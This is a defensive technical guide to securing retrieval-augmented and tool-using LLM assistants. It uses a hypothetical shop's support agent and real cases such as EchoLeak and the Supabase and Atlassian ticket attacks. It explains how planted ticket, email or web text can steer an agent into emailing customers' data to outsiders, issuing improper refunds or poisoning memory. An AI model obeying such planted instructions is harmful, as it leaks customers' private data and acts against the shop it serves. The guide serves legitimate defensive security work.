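# Securing Retrieval, Tool-Using and Agent LLM Systems Before Production

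## How a demo and a production system treat input

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies build applications around such models by adding ordinary software that fetches documents for the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. Securing these applications involves familiar concerns, such as passwords and access rights. It also involves a newer problem, which is that the applications receive their instructions in plain language and also take in a great deal of plain-language text that nobody at the company wrote.

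Demos seldom expose the problem, because the people giving them type sensible questions and load documents they picked themselves. The application may work very well under those conditions. After launch, it also takes input from strangers, a few of them hostile, and from any text they have left where it can read it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) lists lack of confidence in security among the primary reasons AI pilots fail to reach production.

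A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that handles 30,000 conversations a month. It searches 20,000 help pages and past tickets (records of earlier complaints and how staff dealt with them), and can look up orders, issue refunds and send email.

### One request, step by step

A logged-in customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back.

The model was not trained on this shop's returns policy, so the application searches the shop's documents first. The developers have already split the help pages and tickets into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. The application converts the customer's question the same way and retrieves the few passages with the closest numbers: the returns policy, a help page on damaged goods, and two old tickets about kettles. This method,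 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers.

Next the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. Here the application joins the developers' instructions, a description of each tool, the four passages and the customer's message end to end.

The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. It might look like `look_up_order(customer="C-1841")`. The model only writes this text. The shop's code recognises it, queries the order database and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces `issue_refund(order="88213", amount=34.00)`. The payment software issues the refund, and the confirmation is added to the context. On its third run, the model writes a friendly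 reply.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading the results until it judges the task done. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) also counts planning and keeping state from turn to turn among an agent's defining traits. Chu concludes that filtering the input and output is enough to cover an exchange with a plain chatbot, which turns one input into one output, but that an agent can cause harm through a combination of actions even when it had permission to take each one.

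In the demo all of this goes well. The customer gets £34 back in under a minute, and everybody in the room is impressed.

### The same request with a planted ticket

Suppose that two months ago someone else opened a ticket about a cracked kettle lid. Most of it was an ordinary complaint, but one paragraph was addressed to any AI assistant that might handle such complaints later. It described emailing the customer's order details to an outside address as a routine part of the process. Staff answered the complaint and closed the ticket, which went into the searchable collection with all the others.

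Today's customer types the same question as before. The planted ticket is about cracked kettle lids, so the search ranks it near the top and the application puts it in the context. If the model follows the instructions in the ticket, it makes one extra tool call, a request to email the customer's name, address and order. The shop's code confirms that the call is well formed and sends the email. The customer still gets the refund and the friendly reply, and notices nothing wrong.

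No component malfunctioned. The search found relevant text, the model acted on text in its context, and the email tool sent an email. The failure came from assumptions that the demo never had to state: that the shop wrote everything in its collection, that retrieved text serves only as information, that a valid tool call reflects what the customer wants, and that a normal-looking reply means nothing went wrong during the run. The logs may not help much either. Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the audit records look legitimate and detection comes late.

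The planted text also doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that read like routine office business about a restructuring and worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

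The shop's testers would probably miss the ticket. If it turns up in one search out of a thousand, a demo of twenty questions has about a 2% chance of retrieving it. In production, the same ticket reaches about 30 conversations a month, and if the model follows it only one time in fifty, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 45%.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside showed that a user could make a GPT-3 translation prompt print a phrase of the user's choosing instead of translating. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and within the week people had made it disclose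 its instructions and threaten the president.

In those cases the attacker typed the text, which makes the injection direct. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who is not the user can also inject instructions. Text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page and had the chatbot read it. This is indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in content that the system reads. According to the paper, an attacker can leave the text where a search will find it, send it by email (as the later EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot did), or trick users into pasting it in. The attacker needs no account on the target system and need not be online when the attack runs.

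A customer who types a false story to get a refund from the shop is attempting direct injection, and if the tools can reach only that customer's own orders, the shop loses some money. The planted ticket takes effect in someone else's session, with someone else's data in the context, so it can harm people other than the attacker and the shop.

Researchers have demonstrated the ticket version of this attack on real products. In July, Willison (2025) described work by General Analysis in which a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets in a Supabase database. The assistant's database access bypassed the rules that normally limit which rows a user may see, so a customer who planted instructions in a ticket could steer an assistant with access to every row. A month earlier, Willison had covered a similar proof of concept against Atlassian, whose software many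 companies use to track work. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and an employee has the AI process it. The instructions run with the employee's privileges, and the stolen data ends up in the outsider's own ticket. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak by the route General Analysis showed, but it did not dispute the underlying weakness, which it called "a property of how LLMs interact with tools".

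Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the two names interchangeably. Willison (2024) set out to correct this. In his definitions, which the blog maxime.sh reproduces in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. If the two are not joined, the attack is not prompt injection. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to write something obscene has jailbroken it and embarrassed the shop. The planted ticket asks for an email about an order, which the assistant sends all day, so a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag it.

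The term "prompt injection" still has no settled definition. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for text from a third party, which excludes direct injection, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes both. The security vendor Pillar Security notes that two standard references, the 2025 list of LLM risks from the software-security group OWASP and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Buyers may therefore find that a product sold as "prompt injection protection" was built to stop jailbreaks and does not stop attacks that arrive in tickets.

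### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Applications label the parts of the context with role tags, which mark text as the developers' instructions, the user's message or a tool's output. Model makers train their models to give these roles different authority, so that a model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely on them far less than the design requires.

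Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called role probes, on the internal activations of a model. The training data was identical web text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then took messages from 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' words in the tag for tool output. Despite the tag, the models represented text that sounded like a user as user text. Across four open-weight models, the probes gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88% and the tool role never more than 20%.

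The probe readings also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 further trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. Only the wording around the command varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when they registered it most strongly. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also manipulated style directly, using a different attack in which the planted text imitates a model's own reasoning. When a second model reworded the imitation to change its style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

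The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better. In this study, plain injections succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one. A developer who tries a few well-known attacks before launch will see the same result and could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can turn such results into a guarantee. A model begins by converting every token into a vector, and it uses the same conversion whoever wrote the token. The word "refund" gets the same vector in the developers' instructions as in a planted ticket. Now imagine the best possible judge, who sees only a representation inside the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally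 common, the judge's error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical. A distance of 0.9 still leaves an error of 5%, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The overlap is certain for single tokens because both kinds of text use the same words. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has altered each token's representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption reasonable for the models they probed. An attacker can put the same content in unlimited forms (another encoding, another language, some meaningless characters at the end), and a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee that the model will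 make the same decision for all of them. The proof rules out that guarantee but does not give a failure rate. It also applies only where the model's output alone determines what happens, so it does not cover systems in which separate code, known as policy checks, allows or refuses each tool call.

### What SQL had that English lacks

Willison chose the word "injection" because the problem reminded him of an older one. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and careless programs build their queries by gluing strings together:

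```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
```

This works until a customer called O'Brien enters an email address with an apostrophe in it. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the address and parses the rest as SQL, so O'Brien gets an error message. An attacker includes the apostrophe deliberately and follows it with valid SQL.

The cure is the parameterized query:

```
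SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The database first parses the query with a placeholder for the email address, which fixes what the query will do. It inserts the address only afterwards. If the address contains apostrophes, commands or other unexpected text, the database looks for an order with that exact email address and finds none.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, cross-site scripting (where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers) and buffer overflows (where oversized input spills into memory that controls the program). Each confuses data with control. Against the three older attacks, in the paper's words, "detection lost and structure won", meaning that engineers brought them under control by changing how systems handle input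 rather than by getting better at spotting bad input. Parameterized queries work against SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell commands from values. English has no such grammar, and model makers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks does harm because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine inherently handles instructions and data differently, and parameterized queries enforce that existing distinction. Inside an LLM, "there is only ever 'next token'", so training a model to favour instructions, or highlighting which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying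 technology lacks.

David C proposes another comparison, with a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable" and argues that the designer therefore has to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may be a poor use for an LLM. OpenAI, which sells LLMs, is similarly doubtful of a complete fix, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

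People have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. In his 2022 post, Willison wished for an interface with separate slots for the two, and a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had them and was still open to injection through the data slot. By April 2023 he thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. *ASIDE* (2025) makes the distinction inside the model by rotating the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the same word has a different initial vector in an instruction than in a document. Its evaluation uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, with an unrelated instruction inserted into one part or the other. A model scores well if it obeys the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores the same words in the data part. Red Hat calls the approach promising but not yet perfect. The rotation removes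 the initial overlap between instruction and data vectors, but both kinds of text still pass through the same later layers, where they must interact for the model to answer questions about a document.

Even a model with perfect labels would face a difficulty that databases never had, because some retrieved documents contain instructions it should follow. The shop's help page on damaged goods, for example, tells the assistant to ask for a photograph before refunding anything over £50, and the shop wants the assistant to do so. The planted paragraph is also an instruction in a retrieved document. The two differ in who wrote them and what authority the writer had, which can't be determined from the wording.

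### What production has to assume

Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written or altered. Documents are the most obvious source, and tool results are easier to overlook. For example, the record that `look_up_order` returns from the shop's own database may include a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout. The six agencies add that a tool connected in both directions can send potentially arbitrary instructions back to the model.

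Demos also make running costs hard to see. The kettle request took three runs of the model, and at that rate 30,000 conversations need 90,000 runs a month. If 1% of conversations push the agent into a loop of 300 runs, the monthly total roughly doubles. Ambiguous requests and retries can cause this by accident, but attackers can also do it on purpose. The agencies describe "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up computing capacity or paid calls to other services. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks still ranks prompt injection first and includes unbounded consumption as a separate category.

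Failures also spread further in production than in a demo, where someone notices the wrong answer and it does no harm. The agencies warn that in a system of connected agents and tools, one component may treat another's incorrect output as correct and act on it.

| | The demo assumes | Production has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Colleagues who ask clear questions in good faith | Strangers, some of whom want undeserved refunds or other people's data |
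| Documents | Accurate pages that the shop wrote | A mixed collection in which any ticket may carry planted instructions |
| Tool results | Plain facts from the shop's own systems | Records with fields that outsiders filled in |
| Cost | A few model runs per question | Occasional long loops, some of them deliberate |
| Failure | A wrong answer that someone notices | A wrong action behind a normal-looking reply, which other components may build on |

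## Why security belongs before launch, and which parts can wait

The shop will have to secure its assistant eventually, but doing so before launch delays a product that could save the staff a lot of time. A team that has never seen a real attack may also spend the delay working on the wrong things.

The usual argument for securing a system before launch rests on four claims: exposure starts with the first outside document or user, some harm is permanent, planted text stays in storage after the session that introduced it, and some defences require rebuilding the system. The claims vary in strength, and each supports some measures better than others.

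### Testing the four claims

Exposure to attack begins even before launch. Outsiders wrote the past tickets in the shop's collection, so the assistant reads untrusted content from the first day of internal testing. If the test version can send real email, a ticket from last year can already cause a leak. An assistant that reads the web is also exposed from the start. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for web pages containing injections in October 2025, 66% of the archived copies from a year earlier already contained one. Exposure makes an attack possible, but estimating how likely one is requires separate evidence.

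Whether harm is permanent depends on the action. An email containing a customer's name and address can't be recalled. Cryptocurrency transfers are about as hard to reverse, and Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send such transfers. If an agent mistakenly refunds £34, the shop knows what it lost and can absorb it. Permanence is therefore a strong reason to restrict the email tool early, but a weaker reason to restrict small refunds.

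Planted text is a serious problem because it can persist unnoticed. Chu describes a document, retrieved in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In MINJA, an attack that Chu cites, an attacker who could only send queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Planted text is easy to delete once found, but it is hard to find if the shop never recorded where each passage came from. Adding this record, called a provenance label, takes little work when a document enters the collection, but the shop may be unable to reconstruct it later.

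Some protections can be added to a finished application without rebuilding it. A filter can go in front of the application, and Progent, a research system that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules, fits around an existing agent. Parts of the system that other code depends on are harder to change. Suppose the developers gave the assistant one database account that can read every order. To replace it with access to only the logged-in customer's orders, they have to change the order service and the way the application passes on the customer's identity. They also have to repair every feature that relies on the broad access, and before launch there are few of these.

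A rough comparison of costs makes the trade-off clearer. A measure is worth building before launch when

$$C_{\text{before}} + D < q\,C_{\text{after}} + pL$$

Here $C_{\text{before}}$ and $C_{\text{after}}$ are the costs of building the measure before and after launch, and $D$ is the cost of the delay. $q$ is the probability that the product survives long enough to need the measure, $p$ is the probability of an incident in the meantime that the measure would have prevented, and $L$ is the loss from that incident.

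If per-customer access takes two weeks to build now and six weeks later, and half of all pilots get cancelled, then building it later takes three weeks on average, counting cancelled pilots as zero. Building it now is worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks, as long as the loss from the delay is worth less than one week of work. For a filter that takes two days at either time, the only benefit of building it now is $pL$, so the case for building it first depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody knows well.

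### What the incident record shows

In the largest attempt to find out, OWASP (2026) tested practitioners' votes against real incidents for the August edition of its list of the ten main LLM risks. The security vendor ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The votes count for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders chose those weights because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

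Prompt injection ranked as the biggest LLM risk for the third year in a row. It would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The weights make that combination possible. If both scales run from 0 to 1 (the project's actual scoring may differ), a risk that scores 1 in the vote and 0 in the incidents gets 0.75 overall. A risk that scores 1 in the incidents would need more than 0.67 in the vote to beat it. Injection's first place is therefore mostly evidence of what practitioners believe. They may well be right, but the 7,714 incidents don't prove that injection causes the most damage.

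OWASP's explanation for the gap is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which it calls a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This is plausible but hard to refute from these data, because a high count would have shown that injection is dangerous, while a low count is taken to show that defenders are working hard. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many attempts the defenses stopped, which vulnerability databases don't record. It also seems to conflict with what Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, which is that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both can be true if permissions, rather than models, provide most of the defense.

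There are at least three other explanations. Perhaps few criminals have attacked LLM applications yet. Perhaps victims don't notice attacks, or don't report them. The customer in the planted-ticket example got a refund and a friendly reply, so had little reason to suspect an attack. A leak from one shop's private assistant also has no obvious place in a database of flaws in widely used software. Or the way incidents are classified may hide injection. If each incident gets only one category, an investigator who finds customer details in a stranger's inbox may classify the incident as a disclosure of sensitive information, even if injected text caused it.

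The gap is reversed for misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. This pattern is at least consistent with injection being under-reported, since a wrong answer is easy to see and complain about, while a successful injection may leave nothing odd on the screen.

None of this gives a value for $p$. The incident collection has no matching count of applications in use, so the shop can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is in its first year. But in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that votes and incidents agree most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. That risk rose from sixth place to third. The shop decides how much access to grant when it builds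 the assistant, and the evidence for deciding carefully holds whatever the reason for the low injection count.

### Attempts on the live web

Injection attempts are easier to count than successes, at least on public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They reviewed the 31,206 matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 15,387 as injections after excluding text such as tutorials and articles about injections. The web crawl alone found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

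The largest group of these injections, 8,894, was meant to disrupt whatever AI system read the page, and the most common template asks for random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to make bots reveal themselves. (One injection could have several aims.) Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, but those were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which is the kind of agent the shop is building.

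The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, placing each injection in four page formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. These runs had no filters or other application-level defences, so the models themselves ignored most of the injections. This gives OWASP's explanation a little support, though the low rate is also partly due to the poor quality of the attacks.

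A shop should not take much comfort from the 13. The crawl may under-represent pages behind a login, where support tickets usually are, and a search for stock phrases misses attacks that read like routine office business. Only 220 of the injections in the crawl came from users' comments and posts, the nearest public equivalent of a planted ticket. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and it is probably least complete for the attacks that matter most to the shop.

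Google ran a similar scan on several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but Google published only the percentage, not the counts. It saw little sophistication in the attacks and no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google attributes this to such attacks having been difficult and often failing because AI systems that obeyed the injected instructions couldn't carry them out reliably. More capable agents make successful attacks more rewarding, and automation lowers the attacker's costs.

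Some attackers are already trying harder. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques found on live sites. One page sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and tried to fool an AI system that reviews adverts with hidden text claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

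By August 2026 criminals could also buy the tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, starting at around $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. The calendar invitation appears in the victim's calendar without anyone accepting it. An agent that summarises the day's meetings then reads instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the planted text, which would remove the evidence. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and speculates that few criminals have adopted them because deceiving people still works so well.

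Both companies sell protection against these attacks and have reason to stress the danger, which makes their admissions that the attacks have had limited success more credible. A shortage of serious attackers looks like the best explanation for the low incident count on the public web so far, but that shortage may not last. The shop might keep the architecture it chooses for years, and this year's attackers are a poor guide to the attacks it will face over that time.

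### The case for launching sooner

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes the most direct objection in ReversingLabs' account of the OWASP list. He argues that reviewers can inspect ordinary software because it stays the same, but can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it afresh on every run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes, but expects most security teams to add another gate instead. Google likewise says that injection is not a problem you "solve" and then move on from.

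This argument has a lot of merit. A team learns things from a small release that it will not learn from a review meeting, such as how customers phrase their complaints, which old tickets the search keeps finding and which refunds the staff would have refused.

A small release is much worse at revealing rare attacks. Suppose the shop opens the assistant to 1% of its traffic, or 300 conversations a month. We can use the earlier rates for the planted ticket, where one search in a thousand retrieves it and the model obeys it one time in fifty. The chance of retrieving it at least once that month is then about 26%, and the chance of a leak is about 0.6%. A month without a leak is therefore almost no evidence that the collection is free of planted text. A small release also gives fast feedback only on failures that someone can see.

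Controls can also make the product worse. If one conversation in ten ends in a refund and a person spends two minutes approving each, the shop has created 100 hours of work a month, much of it spent confirming the assistant's decisions. Khodayari and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by accident. When they gave models web pages as plain text, the models followed 3.9% of the injections. Supplying the full HTML cut this to 1.1%, probably because the markup showed that the injected text was hidden. But 20.3% of runs then failed because the pages were too long for some models. With a compact snapshot that kept the page's structure, the models also followed 1.1% of the injections, and only 3.5% of runs failed, about a sixth of the rate with full HTML. These side effects are a reason to choose controls carefully rather than leave them out.

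A team that waits for better models may get more resistance to injection, but even a small risk per attempt adds up when planted text stays in the collection. In the same experiment, small models followed 4.2% of the injections and closed commercial models followed 0.6%. If the search retrieves a planted ticket 30 times a month and each retrieval carries an independent 0.6% risk, the chance of at least one success is about 17% in a month and 89% in a year. The real chance could be lower, because a model that ignores a passage once will tend to ignore it again, or higher, because the 0.6% comes from clumsy web text that an attacker could improve on.

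Better models are also easy to adopt later, because the shop can replace the model without rewriting its order system. Expected progress is therefore a good reason to postpone elaborate work on making the current model harder to fool. But an account that can read every order remains just as dangerous if the better model is fooled once.

### Sorting the measures

OWASP's advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that a model's credential should give access only to what the model needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. He said that if a deceived agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, the result is a log entry rather than a breach.

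These measures belong before launch because they are hard to change later or because a single failure without them could be irreversible. Record-keeping also belongs before launch, because tool calls can't be logged after the fact.

Spending limits need to be in place at launch, but they can't be accurate until there is data from real use. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security recommends budgets per user and per session, caps on an agent's steps and tool calls, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal use. The shop can start by guessing that no legitimate refund takes more than 20 runs of the model, then correct that number, perhaps to 8 or 35, after a month of real conversations.

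| Measure at the shop | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit order look-ups to the logged-in customer | Before launch | Other features soon come to depend on broader access |
| Give the assistant its own short-lived, revocable credentials | Before launch | A stolen long-lived credential works until someone notices |
| Stop text in a ticket from choosing where email goes | Before launch | Nobody can recall a sent email |
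| Record the source of each passage and log each tool call | Before launch | The shop may be unable to reconstruct missing records |
| Send every tool call through one checkpoint | Before launch | Later rules need a single place to act |
| Add finer rules at that checkpoint | Can follow | The checkpoint already exists |
| Add text filters, reword prompts, change the model | Can follow | These fit around finished code |
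| Set filter thresholds, refund ceilings and step limits | Rough values at launch, then tune | Only live traffic shows what normal use looks like |

"Can follow" assumes that the earlier rows are in place. If the shop launches with an account that can read every order, a filter becomes its main protection and must also be ready before launch, although it is a weak substitute.

The shop can also launch sooner by giving the assistant less access at first. If the assistant keeps full access, an attacker could still reach every order with one planted paragraph, even in a release to 1% of customers. If the shop instead leaves out the past tickets and the email tool, it can open the assistant to many more people and put off much of the work on planted tickets and outgoing email until it adds those features back.

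## Listing what the system reads, holds and can do

The shop can withhold only the access it knows the assistant has. Security engineers identify that access through threat modelling, which means working out who could harm a system, by what route and how badly, before anyone tries. For an LLM application, they list what the system reads, holds and can do, then look for routes that connect items on different lists.

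### What it reads, and who can write it

The team starts by listing everything that can enter the model's context and who can change it. Ownership of a data source doesn't reliably show who can change its contents. For example, the shop owns its order database, but people outside the shop can write the delivery notes stored there.

| Source of text | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's developers, and the supplier of any bought-in tool |
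| Help pages | Staff with editing rights |
| Past tickets | Anyone who has ever opened a ticket, plus staff |
| The customer's message | Whoever is logged in, including a thief with a stolen password |
| Photographs of damaged goods | The customer, or whoever made the picture |
| Order records | The shop's software, but customers type the delivery note |
| Payment confirmations | The payment company |

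The table includes photographs because one help page has an instruction for the assistant to ask for a picture before refunding more than £50. A model that can check a picture for damage, such as a cracked lid, can also read any text in it, and that text could contain malicious instructions. Invicti notes that the 2026 OWASP list now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

The customer's message should be trusted for some decisions and not for others. A customer may decide where a replacement kettle goes, but not what the refund policy is or what happens to anyone else's order. It helps to write down what each author may decide, because the shop's code will have to enforce those limits.

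### What it holds

The list of data should include everything the assistant can access with its credentials, which is often far more than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension that is meant to read one user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to every user's documents.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. In the kettle request, the model wrote `look_up_order(customer="C-1841")`, copying the customer number from its context. If the order service accepts whatever number it receives, a customer who gets the model to write C-1842 will see a stranger's orders, even though the assistant's login is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent has authority to take, so security teams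 must check on whose behalf it is acting.

The assistant also holds text that the shop never meant customers to see, such as the developers' instructions and the tool descriptions. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover this text and keeping passwords and access tokens out of it.

### What it can do

The obvious actions are issuing refunds and sending emails. The team can check each tool for the three causes of excessive agency. An email tool that accepts any address has more functionality than a shop needs to email its own customers. An order account that can open every record has too many permissions. A refund tool that pays out any amount without a further check has too much autonomy.

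Ways of sending data out are harder to list because many of them don't look like tools. If the chat window loads pictures automatically, the model can write a reply containing a picture whose web address includes the customer's postcode. When the customer's browser requests the picture, it sends the postcode to whoever runs the server at that address. Respan (2026), a vendor's guide to the OWASP list, also lists tool call arguments, logs, usage data and response times as channels through which private data can leak. The team should check who can read each one, because a log that only two engineers can open is a smaller worry than one the shop sends to an outside analytics company.

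Anything the assistant can write and later read belongs in the list of sources as well as the list of actions. For instance, if the shop saves each conversation as a ticket, a hostile message can later appear in the assistant's search results.

### Tracing the paths

For each source that a customer or outsider can write to, the team now works out which data and actions someone could reach by writing to it, assuming the model will follow any instructions in the text. This assumption is deliberately harsh, in line with OWASP's advice to plan for a fooled model, and it saves time because nobody has to guess how persuasive a ticket might be. A path from the text to data or an action exists if the shop's code would carry out the model's calls.

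The shop has four such sources: tickets, messages, photographs and order records. Suppose the team lists three kinds of data (the customer's own orders, everyone else's orders and the hidden instructions) and three ways data can leave the system (email, links or pictures in a reply, and the text of the reply). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible leaks. Pairing each of the four sources with each of two actions, refunding and emailing, adds eight possible harmful actions, for a total of 44.

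Most of the 44 paths need little discussion. Some are intended, such as a customer's message causing that customer's own order to appear in the reply. The team can merge others that need the same fix, such as those in which a ticket or a delivery note could cause an email to an outside address. The team should write each remaining path as a sentence that says who does what: someone opens a ticket, another customer's question retrieves it, and the email tool sends that customer's address to the person who wrote the ticket. A path that nobody can describe this way probably isn't real.

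### The lethal trifecta

A well-known way to find many of the worst attack paths in about a minute is to check whether one system combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Willison (2025) warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can plant text that makes an agent with all three fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one capability blocks that route.

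Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers had found this pattern by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. A single connector between an AI agent and GitHub, where developers store code, supplied the whole combination. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, and it could also read private code and publish changes. Vendors fixed almost all the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but people who connect tools from several suppliers have no vendor to do this for them.

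The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that blocking the routes by which data can leave a system takes care. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot was meant to display links only to approved internal addresses, but its filter missed a less common way of writing links and images. One of the approved domains would also forward requests to outside servers.

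The attackers also repeated the instructions within one email under headings on different subjects, so that many ordinary questions would retrieve it. An attacker could use the same method to raise the shop's earlier figure of one search in a thousand. If a planted ticket covers ten subjects as common as cracked kettles, it reaches about 300 conversations a month instead of 30. If the model still follows the instructions one time in fifty, the chance of at least one leak in a month rises from about 45% to more than 99%.

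When the attacker is the customer in the chat, the assistant's reply can give them the data directly. The shop's assistant therefore has the full trifecta even without an email tool, as long as the order service accepts any customer number. A team can easily miss this if it only removes the email tool and blocks links and pictures.

A larger gap is that the trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose a planted ticket tells the assistant to refund every kettle complaint in full, whatever the policy. No private data leaves the system, but at 30 retrievals a month and £34 a kettle, the shop could lose up to £1,020 a month. A shop can tolerate that loss, but the same kind of attack would be far worse on an agent that can delete accounts or change bank details. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and credits a rule from Meta with filling it.

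### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a payment or a record. A new session begins with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developers must provide "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

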